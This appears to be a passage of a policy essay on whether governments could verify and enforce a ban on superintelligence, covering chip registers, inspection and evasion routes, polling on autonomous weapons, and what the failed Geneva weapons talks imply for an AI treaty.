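The register in the draft agreement would cover any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and list their chips, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about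 two years to complete a training run of the size the draft prohibits, so a single cluster below the limit would be of little use to a country trying to cheat.

Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer coded messages from several dozen servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would show roughly how far the chip was from that server, because no signal can travel faster than light. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this feasible fairly soon and cites an estimate that the servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could have a device somewhere else answer in the chip's place.

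Site inspection needs no new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities, and Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors inside a building can often make up for missing technical tools. But the inspectors would have to enter rival powers' data centres, including military ones. For suspected secret sites, the draft provides for "challenge inspections", at most 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. These need the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this mechanism, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates for the two governments' veto by giving both of them everything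 the inspectors collect elsewhere.

Power monitoring works best for large data centres, which utilities already meter and whose heat infrared cameras can detect. Small clusters are harder to spot, because sixteen H100 chips draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars. A weather simulation can also draw as much power as AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms.

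The hardest part of checking compliance is finding out what the chips are doing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

That 2025 paper points out that a prohibited computation in a data centre leaves no physical trace. Operators could instead declare what their chips had done, and inspectors could check the declarations by repeating a sample of the work on computers that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart say such computers would be difficult to achieve. Programs that recognise training from a data centre's power use and network traffic have reached 95 per cent accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to evade detection.

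A cruder method, limiting how fast chips can communicate, looks more promising. With current techniques, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer users' questions. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could then run existing models but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. If nothing else gives enough assurance, the draft would require owners to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stay off.

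Secure meters built into the chips would be less intrusive. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Ansari also rated 20 hardware mechanisms. Most of the ones a treaty would need most were still at the research stage, and the main exception was physical inspection.

Intelligence services would look for whatever the registers missed. The draft would protect informers and offer them asylum, and officials would interview researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. If a government recruited many of them for a secret project, other governments might notice.

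### How the checks could weaken

Better algorithms reduce the equipment needed to cheat. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After one year of progress at the slow end of that range, the 16 H100s that need two years for a prohibited run could train an equally capable model in about eight months. At the fast end, they would need 12 days. Inspectors would have to register smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

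Developers can also spread training over many sites. By 2025, start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise. These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and it was unclear whether the method could scale to match them. The draft would restrict research on the method, but companies are still publishing such research.

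Some gains in capability come after the main training run. Fine-tuning, a further round of training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, and Ansari quotes researchers who consider it too common for regulators to track. A developer could also train a large illegal "teacher" model in secret, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model within the limit, and inspectors who missed the first run would find no violation in the second.

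Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months on 3 December. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If the leading companies built a dangerous model, the public might be able to download a similar one within a year. The largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so nobody could collect all the copies. The draft would only stop people from training such models much further.

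Smuggled chips may never appear in a register. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he now believed smuggling was happening, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Smugglers leave few formal records, so the size of the hidden stock is very uncertain. Even a small stock could matter, because by the draft's figures 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a prohibited training run in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues are not sure that anyone would find a data centre of that size.

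### The closing window

Barnett, who helped to write the draft agreement, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Four are reversible. For example, a government that refuses to admit inspectors can change its mind. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to many owners. The other five would be almost impossible to reverse. They include better algorithms, which nobody can make researchers forget.

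Inspection would change most once someone trained a model that was itself dangerous, or that could do much of the work of building one. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train can run on a few, so inspectors would have to monitor small clusters everywhere. Deleting the model would not reassure other governments, since its owner could not prove that no copy remained. METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests such models may be close.

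Barnett warns that continuing current trends may make restraint impossible, not just more expensive, but gives no date and doubts that anyone would recognise the point of no return in advance. Barnett's institute favours a halt, which might be a reason to discount the urgency, but Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, reaches a similar conclusion about the hardware. The best checks will take years to build, and by then chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can supervise. Strict export controls could speed up this change by pushing China to build its own industry.

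### What one undetected violation would cost

Inspectors enforcing a superintelligence ban would have more to look at than those enforcing an autonomous weapons ban, but they could miss far fewer violations before the ban failed. A state that hid a thousand autonomous drones might win a battle with them, but using them would probably arouse suspicion, and other armies could respond in kind. A treaty that most states obeyed would still keep many such weapons out of use. If campaigners are right about superintelligence, one successful hidden project would permanently defeat the ban.

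The chance of catching a secret superintelligence project depends heavily on how long it takes. Suppose inspectors, spies and informers together have a one in five chance of discovering it each month. They would have about a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of discovering a project that lasts a year, but only a 49 per cent chance if it lasts three months. Better algorithms help a cheating state because they reduce both the equipment and the time a project needs.

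The high stakes might also persuade governments to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. Wan and colleagues found that the most durable inspection systems arose when undetected cheating would have been catastrophic for rivals and they had no other way to discover it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks on their nuclear forces despite deep distrust. But agreements with independent verification have become rare. States concluded 17 in the 1990s and none in the following decade, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The United States and China have never had a bilateral nuclear inspection treaty, so they lack the decades of practice that Washington and Moscow had at inspecting each other's missiles.

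## Public pressure, and technology that outruns the talks

Voters might push a government into a ban that its armed forces dislike. Most survey respondents say they oppose autonomous weapons, and campaigners have cited those surveys for more than a decade.

### What the polls measure

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the best-known surveys from the polling company Ipsos. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) covers an online poll of 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. It then asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. On average, 61 per cent were opposed, 21 per cent were in favour and 17 per cent had no opinion. In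 ten countries, including China, India and Russia, the sample was richer, more urban or better educated than the general population.

Opposition to autonomous weapons rose from 56 per cent in January 2017 to 61 per cent in late 2018, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019). It then stayed at that level.

These questions were about using the weapons, and people can oppose that without wanting a treaty. In October 2019 YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their country should work towards an international ban, and 73 per cent said yes. But Human Rights Watch noted in *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) that none of the ten governments was then working for new international law.

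Public opinion has not predicted policy in other countries either. Ipsos found 73 per cent opposed to autonomous weapons in Turkey in its latest survey and 74 per cent in South Korea in 2018, yet European diplomats named both governments among those resisting binding rules in November 2026. The most likely explanation is that few people feel strongly enough about the issue to change their vote. Some respondents may have had no opinion before the survey.

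Autonomous weapons get more support when a survey asks about defence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, they gave the lowest average rating to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but that rating was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

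### Protecting one's own troops

The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran an experiment with American respondents to test how firm the opposition was. He asked some a neutral question and gave others a reason to want the weapons, for instance that they would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Only the wording differed, so he could attribute differences between the groups to it.

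When respondents were given no reason for using autonomous weapons, 48 per cent opposed them, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support reached 61 per cent when the weapons protected American soldiers and outperformed other options, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of survey research. It was 41 per cent when the weapons were for attack and worked no better than other options. Horowitz concluded in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that opposition depends on context. He thought it too early to say that the weapons offend the "public conscience" mentioned in the Martens Clause.

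Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found most Americans opposed to autonomous weapons, criticised Horowitz's survey in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She wrote that Horowitz had given people only favourable scenarios, and none in which the weapons malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. She also distinguished conscience from preference. Pollsters can raise support for torture by describing a ticking bomb, but this does not show that people have no moral objection to torture. She added that 50 per cent of Horowitz's respondents remained opposed even after he had primed them. That figure and the 61 per cent in favour add up to more than 100 per cent, so hers probably covers a different set of scenarios.

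Horowitz replied that he had left out unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed, and he wanted to know how far that opposition went. Carpenter's argument about the Martens Clause is stronger, since a law based on conscience should not depend on who benefits. But Horowitz's experiment is more useful for understanding the politics, because a government that wants autonomous weapons will tell voters that they save soldiers' lives. Carpenter found that Americans who supported the weapons already gave this reason. She wrote for Good Authority that they mostly spoke of protecting "our troops" and seldom mentioned foreign civilians.

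Later experiments covered some of the missing scenarios. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that Americans' attitudes depend on how error-prone they think the weapons are. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target moved opinion in much the same way in all four countries, and that whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found that moral conviction was common, but that some people's views depended on results, especially on whether the weapons protected civilians. Opposition could therefore shrink or grow depending on how often the weapons kill the wrong people.

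Campaigners may find it hardest to answer the argument that rivals are developing such weapons. In a 2018 poll of 2,000 American internet users, Brookings found that support for AI in warfare rose if adversaries were developing it. Even then, only 51 per cent of men and 39 per cent of women were in favour.

### A message borrowed from land mines

Campaigners against land mines and cluster munitions could say that these weapons cannot tell a soldier from a child. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said much the same about autonomous weapons. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that this message suits autonomous weapons poorly. A mine will never be able to recognise a child, but a drone's software might, and then the objection would no longer apply. The message also implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as they spare civilians. And it gives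 governments a reason to restrict the weapons to places without civilians, such as the high seas, instead of banning them.

The two German political scientists later compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and land mines, and found that the earlier campaigns had other advantages it could not copy. Lasers burn retinas and mines tear off legs, but autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury. Field hospitals had given the land mine campaign statistics and photographs of victims, and studies had shown that mines rarely affected the outcome of a war. The phrase "killer robots" attracts journalists, but they tend to illustrate it with the Terminator, which helps opponents dismiss the weapons as science fiction. The land mine campaign also had Canada's leadership and more than a thousand member organisations. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had 172 in early 2021, according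 to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021).

Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first. They argue that an algorithm that selects and kills a person treats that person as a data point, without understanding what taking a life means. This applies to soldiers as well as civilians, and better sensors would not change it. Critics object that the dead are dead either way. Rosert and Sauer answer that how people are killed matters to the victim, and even more to the society doing the killing, where no individual would bear the moral burden. Critics also call dignity vague. Rosert and Sauer reply that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are vague too, yet the laws of war rely on both. In their later comparison, they proposed that states codify a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of trying to ban a class of weapon that nobody can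 define. They also wanted the Convention's parties to start voting, which they thought its text allowed.

Supporters of the dignity argument have to explain why a shell is acceptable and a drone that looks for its target is not. A gunner who shells a map reference does not know who will die either, and few people think this violates the victims' dignity. Ipsos' results favour the supporters' approach. Of the people who opposed the weapons, 66 per cent said that machines should not be allowed to kill, while 42 per cent worried about technical failures and 24 per cent about illegality. But the later experiments show that many people also care about mistakes.

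Campaigners can answer that they never relied on civilian harm alone. Human Rights Watch appealed to the public conscience in 2012, and Christof Heyns raised dignity in his UN report the following year. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) notes that by 2024 the Campaign was warning that the technology reduces people "to data points". The Campaign's current demand to prohibit weapons that target people would protect soldiers too. Campaigners also had a practical reason to talk about civilians in Geneva, because the Convention deals with the laws of war, and Rosert and Sauer admit that dignity counts for less there. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, responds to recent setbacks by proposing that campaigners adapt their methods, keep their principles and work harder.

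A better message might have won over some undecided governments. It probably would not have changed the result, because the Campaign has moved much closer to the message Rosert and Sauer wanted, and the United States and Russia still object.

### A harm nobody has suffered

Polls on superintelligence look much like those on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults shortly before it released its 2025 statement. Of those surveyed, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept a delay and people who want a permanent ban.

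Horowitz's experiment suggests how this majority could shrink. A government that opposed a ban would tell voters that superintelligence will cure diseases and that China will build it first. Fear of AI also does not necessarily make people favour restraint. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who see AI as risky to support military AI less, but those people supported it slightly more. Perhaps they think a powerful technology is dangerous to leave to rivals, or they take AI more seriously. The survey does not show which explanation is right.

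Advocates of a superintelligence ban could also repeat the mistake that Rosert and Sauer describe. The claim that nobody can control superintelligence depends on the present state of engineering, like the claim that a drone cannot recognise a civilian. Each new model that behaves well will make that claim less convincing, whether or not the danger has passed. The institute's statement partly allows for this by also requiring "strong public buy-in", which no technical advance can supply.

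Governments sometimes act on a harm that hardly anyone has suffered, as they did with blinding lasers. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban, and everyone could imagine going blind. The harm from superintelligence is much harder to imagine, and governments would give up far more by banning it. On the other hand, the people deciding whether to ban superintelligence would be among its victims, whereas a minister who buys autonomous weapons expects them to be used against other people.

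A serious accident might change minds, but the record on military AI is discouraging. Six months after a missile hit the school in Minab, probably because of outdated targeting data, American and Russian diplomats reportedly had the Geneva text stripped of its requirement that humans check AI-identified targets.

The Chernobyl disaster is a more hopeful precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted two treaties, one on warning each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping afterwards. They moved quickly because the fallout crossed borders and the treaties required little of them. They did not agree to stop building reactors. A bad AI accident would probably lead first to similar duties to report incidents and share information. To produce a ban, it would have to frighten the governments that are ahead in AI and convince them that the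 cause was AI in general and not one careless company. They might instead decide that they needed more powerful AI to defend themselves.

### From prevention to rules for weapons in use

Unlike a campaign that follows an accident, the campaign against autonomous weapons began when there was nothing yet to see. In *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, Sauer (2016) argued that this early stage was the time for a ban. In February 2021 Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, was still calling for "strong preventive measures".

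The next month, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya published what many newspapers took to be the first account of an autonomous weapon attacking people. It concerned fighting in 2020, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The pursuers' weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel wrote that such weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator. But it did not show that any drone had chosen its own target in the fighting, or say clearly that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer, STM, said afterwards that the Kargu-2 cannot attack a target unless an operator presses a button.

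The case remains unresolved because the same drone can operate with or without human control. That ambiguity made it hard to say when a ban would stop being preemptive. Opponents of a treaty could call the weapons hypothetical one year and an established part of modern armies a few years later, though no clear event had marked the change.

Over the same period, the Campaign moved away from a purely preemptive ban. By 2019 its treaty proposals included a general duty to keep the use of force under human control, covering old weapons as well as new ones. Two-tier proposals followed. The Campaign changed its approach partly because autonomous weapons were hard to define and partly because the technology was spreading. Rules for weapons already in use may require an army to modify or scrap equipment in the middle of a war, such as the one in Ukraine.

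Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018) that norms develop from the way armed forces design, test and operate weapons, as well as from treaties and public argument. In their account, what soldiers do routinely comes to seem appropriate, so practice can settle questions that diplomats are still debating.

Automatic ship guns show how military practice can set the standard for human control without a formal decision. Navies wrote manuals and trained crews on the assumption that a person would watch the screen and intervene only if something went wrong. Decades later, hardly anyone proposes to ban such guns, and most definitions of adequate human control allow them, though no conference ever decided that this kind of supervision was enough. An army that spends years approving targets suggested by software may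 likewise come to regard a quick glance as human control.

Deployment also gives more people a reason to oppose a ban. Manufacturers have factories and export orders, officers have built careers on the new units, and soldiers who believe a drone saved their lives will not want to give it up. A ban is still possible. Governments banned mines when they were standard equipment in most armies, but armies could do without them, and everyone could see the victims.

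Governments have banned weapons either before armies cared about them or after the suffering had become obvious. For most of the past thirteen years, autonomous weapons have fit neither case, because armies already wanted them but campaigners had few victims to point to. If the weapons are used more, the suffering they cause could still give campaigners the evidence they need. Advocates of a superintelligence ban cannot count on a second chance like this, because if they are right about the danger, nobody would be able to negotiate after the disaster.

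### How long governments have

A superintelligence ban would still be preemptive today, and it could let people keep using the AI models they already rely on. Barnett nonetheless expects dependence on AI to make restraint harder. Investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, companies are lobbying against regulation, and people are growing attached to AI companions and assistants. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, but the companies' political influence as reversible.

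AI has improved much faster than the diplomacy has progressed. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Over the same period, the mandate in Geneva changed from "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument".

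Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast was 2050 for a lesser milestone, AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Recent experience supports the shorter estimates. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress.

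Whether another thirteen years of talks would be too long depends on which forecast is right. The table gives the chance that governments would finish a treaty before anyone builds an uncontrollable superintelligence. It assumes that the chance of someone building one is the same every year until a treaty reduces it to zero. Fourteen months is how long the land mine treaty took.

| Chance each year | Treaty after 14 months | After 5 years | After 13 years |
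|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| 10% | 88% | 59% | 25% |
| 25% | 71% | 24% | 2% |

At 3 per cent a year, the chance reaches one half after about 23 years, close to the expert panel's date, and thirteen years of talks would have a one in three chance of being too slow. At 25 per cent, which is nearer to Christiano's view, they would almost certainly be too slow. The last column understates the risk, because thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. The yearly chance would probably also rise as AI improved, which makes an early start more valuable than the table suggests.

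The companies could slow down on their own while governments negotiate, and they have begun to discuss it. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits could have a larger effect if other companies accepted it, but the companies have not yet agreed on what to measure.

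These steps show that a company can act in weeks, without anyone else's consent. So far they have gained very little time. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and its competitors have not stopped.

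Governments could gain time by first agreeing to a temporary halt on the largest training runs and settling the permanent rules afterwards. Without a halt, even a fairly quick negotiation might finish too late. The ban on blinding lasers took six years from the Red Cross's first expert meeting to the agreement in Vienna. If the risk of the technology arriving first were 10 per cent each year, talks of that length would have a 53 per cent chance of finishing in time.

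## How much one failed campaign can show

In April 2026, seven months before the Geneva conference, *The Treaty That Explains Everything* (2026), a newsletter from the company Electe, gave the autonomous weapons treaty no realistic chance of meeting its deadline, and that forecast was right. It also called the reason "the best predictor" of how global AI regulation would go over the next decade.

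Adam Thierer had reached a similar view in a 2023 study of killer robots and superintelligence for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. His *New report do we need global government to address AI risk* (Technology Liberation Front, 2023) draws lessons from the killer robots debate about what won't work, and calls AI bans and pauses "largely futile because many nations will not agree to them". He would rather governments, developers and professional bodies keep talking and build ethical norms. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) adds that global AI safety depends on American leadership in the technology, not on more treaties.

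A full version of the pessimistic argument would run like this:

1. The campaign for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons failed.
2. It failed because certain conditions for a ban were missing, such as low military value and a clear definition.
3. A superintelligence ban lacks the same conditions at least as badly.
4. Nothing else about superintelligence makes up for them.
5. So states are unlikely to ban superintelligence.

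### Has the campaign failed?

The expert group has until 2028 to work out an instrument, which could still be binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, nevertheless describes the November talks as a collapse.

A treaty in 2028 would come late, though. After the conference, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians" already. If so, the treaty would restrict weapons that armies were using, as the land mine treaty did. It would be weak evidence that states can ban a technology in advance, as they would have to do with superintelligence. As a precedent for such a ban, then, the campaign has mostly failed. The exception is weapons that target people, which armies still seem to use rarely. A ban on those in 2028 would be partly preemptive, and a pessimist would have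 to count it as a success.

### Which obstacle stopped the ban?

It is harder to say why the campaign failed, because more than one obstacle may have been enough to stop it. The United States and Russia might have refused a treaty in any forum because they wanted the weapons. Even if they had agreed to one, the consensus rule would have let another government block it. If each obstacle was enough on its own, removing one would not have changed the outcome, and this single failure cannot show how much each mattered.

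The answer matters because a superintelligence ban would share only some of these obstacles. Its supporters could negotiate outside the Convention, but they would still face governments that want the technology. Two other campaigns help separate the causes. The ban on blinding lasers, which armies hardly wanted, passed under the consensus rule. The land mine campaign avoided the rule but did not win over the United States, Russia or China. These results suggest that military value matters most, and that the consensus rule mainly determines whether a reluctant state can hold up everyone else. But two cases are weak evidence, since lasers and mines differ in many other ways.

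The claim that a superintelligence ban lacks the same conditions "at least as badly" is too sweeping. For example, inspectors can count AI chips, but they cannot see whether a drone's software waits for human approval. However, if military value matters most, easier verification may not help much, and the argument depends mainly on whether governments want superintelligence even more than they want autonomous weapons.

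Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, and that the United States and China are investing so heavily for this reason. In arguing for a ban, Browne also assumes that governments seek power and avoid ruin. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the technology would bring power or ruin.

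For now, the way the technology appears to leaders favours the pessimists. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* observes that information technologies do intangible harm and have many uses, so leaders feel little urgency to control them, especially if control means giving up a national advantage, and it asks, "Why would AGI be an exception?" Advocates of a ban can answer that an AI takeover would be a very tangible harm, but leaders would have to act on a prediction that it will happen.

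### What fear and crisis can do

Fear might make up for the missing conditions. Tech Policy Press' *Why fear matters in governing military AI* credits fear of nuclear catastrophe with building public support for arms control, and pressure from scientists and health organisations with producing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The second example is less convincing because low military value also helped. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its armed forces saw little use for them.

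Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that major changes to global institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. Chesterman acknowledges that governments sometimes act quickly, as they did to protect the ozone layer, but they have done much less about climate change despite fairly clear scientific agreement. AI is changing faster than the climate, and there is no such agreement about its dangers. If Chesterman is right, a superintelligence ban may need a crisis that frightens governments but still leaves them in charge.

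Something a little like that happened in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed how easily AI could break into classified American systems. Miotti reports that the Trump administration responded with voluntary reviews of AI models before release. Chesterman also saw signs that worries about cybersecurity were changing governments' calculations. So a frightening demonstration can prompt a government to act without a disaster, though voluntary reviews are only a small step towards a ban.

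A superintelligence ban could be unlikely even if the argument from the Geneva talks is weak. Governments have rarely given up anything so valuable before they had it, so someone who had never heard of the talks would still have reason to doubt that a ban would happen. How much the talks show depends on how much they should lower that person's estimate of the chance of a ban.

### How far the failure should move a forecast

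Suppose someone gives 30 per cent to the view that major powers can ban a useful AI capability in advance. This person thinks the Geneva campaign had a 60 per cent chance of failing if that view is true, and a 95 per cent chance if it is false. After the failure, Bayes' theorem gives the view a probability of

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.845 ≈ 21 per cent.

The campaign fails in 845 of 1,000 imagined worlds that fit these beliefs. In 180 of those 845, the major powers can still ban such a capability.

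The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on how surprising the failure would be if such bans were possible.

| Assumptions | Belief before | Chance of failure if the view is true | Chance of failure if it is false | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30% | 60% | 95% | 21% |
| The Convention nearly always fails | 30% | 90% | 95% | 29% |
| Autonomous weapons were an easy case | 30% | 20% | 95% | 8% |
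| An optimist | 60% | 60% | 95% | 49% |
| A pessimist | 5% | 60% | 95% | 3% |

Some evidence supports the second row. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian as reporting that the Convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. A forum with that record would probably have failed whether or not the major powers could agree elsewhere. But supporters of a ban could have moved to another forum and didn't, so the failure is somewhat more informative than the Convention's record alone would suggest.

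Given the starting numbers, a success would have raised the estimated probability that the major powers can make such bans from 30 per cent to 77 per cent, because a treaty was very unlikely if they couldn't. The campaign's failure is much weaker evidence, because most people expected it whether or not the powers could make such bans.

The drop is smaller while the outcome is unsettled. If there is still a 10 per cent chance that the talks produce something that counts as a preemptive ban, the estimate should be about 27 per cent (0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 77). Someone who lowered the estimate to 21 per cent after the disappointing conference of 2021, and then applied the same reduction again after November 2026, would get 15 per cent. That would count the same failure twice, because both conferences belong to one campaign, with many of the same governments objecting for much the same reasons.

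Wan and colleagues point out that the major powers now resisting rules on autonomous weapons also blocked a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. Because the same governments were involved, the two failures are not independent, and they may be better evidence about those governments than about bans in general. They are still relevant to superintelligence, because a ban would need the consent of some of the same governments.

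Finally, governments might be able to ban a useful capability and still not ban superintelligence. If there is a one-in-four chance that they would ban it if they could, the failure in Geneva lowers the overall chance of a ban from an already low 7.5 per cent to about 5 per cent.

### Aguirre's dry run

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, expected more from the weapons campaign. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), he called governing these weapons a "dry-run" for governing AGI. In both cases, a government or company that fears coming second will neglect safety. Both also involve machines that are hard to predict and are dangerous at first because they are incompetent, and later because they are competent.

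Aguirre also thought autonomous weapons offered military powers the "easiest possible opportunity for a 'win'" in working together. The public disliked the weapons, most AI researchers opposed an arms race, and no strong interest group was pushing for them.

If that was right, the failure is very bad news. Someone who agreed with Aguirre should have expected the campaign to succeed if any such ban was possible, as in the third row of the table, where the estimate falls to 8 per cent. A ban has become harder to win since 2020, as the war in Ukraine has created an industry around drones and the Pentagon has asked for more than $50 billion for autonomous warfare. This helps to excuse the result in November 2026, but it does not explain why states failed to act before 2022, when conditions were about as good as Aguirre described.

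Some readers doubted from the start that the weapons were a good test. One commenter on the post gave at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from attempts to do science or sell services, and did not see how treaties about warfare would help in that case. Aguirre conceded that the weapons work would be less relevant if AGI developed mainly in the private sector, with governments playing a secondary part. So far it has developed that way, which makes the weapons campaign weaker evidence in either direction. Governments may come to play a larger part, since the US government has already used export controls to decide who may use Anthropic's models.

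The same commenter worried that a useless treaty on weapons would use up the goodwill that regulators would later need for AGI. Aguirre expected instead that each agreement would create precedents and make the next one easier. Without a treaty, nobody has been able to test either prediction. The campaign's failure makes a superintelligence ban seem less likely, and if Aguirre was right, it also deprives such a ban of the experience and institutions that a weapons treaty would have provided.

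### Which precedents count

Another commenter compared Aguirre's proposal to environmental rules that the commenter believed had crippled the economy. Aguirre replied that the right comparison was with arms control agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Outer Space Treaty. Advocates of a superintelligence ban now draw similar comparisons. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying CFCs. On the site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that humanity has managed nuclear proliferation fairly well for eighty years, and they treat the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement.

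These agreements achieved a great deal, but none of them came before the technology.

| Agreement | What existed at the time | What the leading states gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states had nuclear weapons | None of the weapons they had |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Several states had run weapons programmes | Weapons that most armies found hard to use, though the Soviet Union secretly kept its programme |
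| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Refrigerators and spray cans around the world used CFCs | Chemicals that industry could replace |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Armies had large stockpiles and had used them in several wars | Stockpiles that they no longer relied on |

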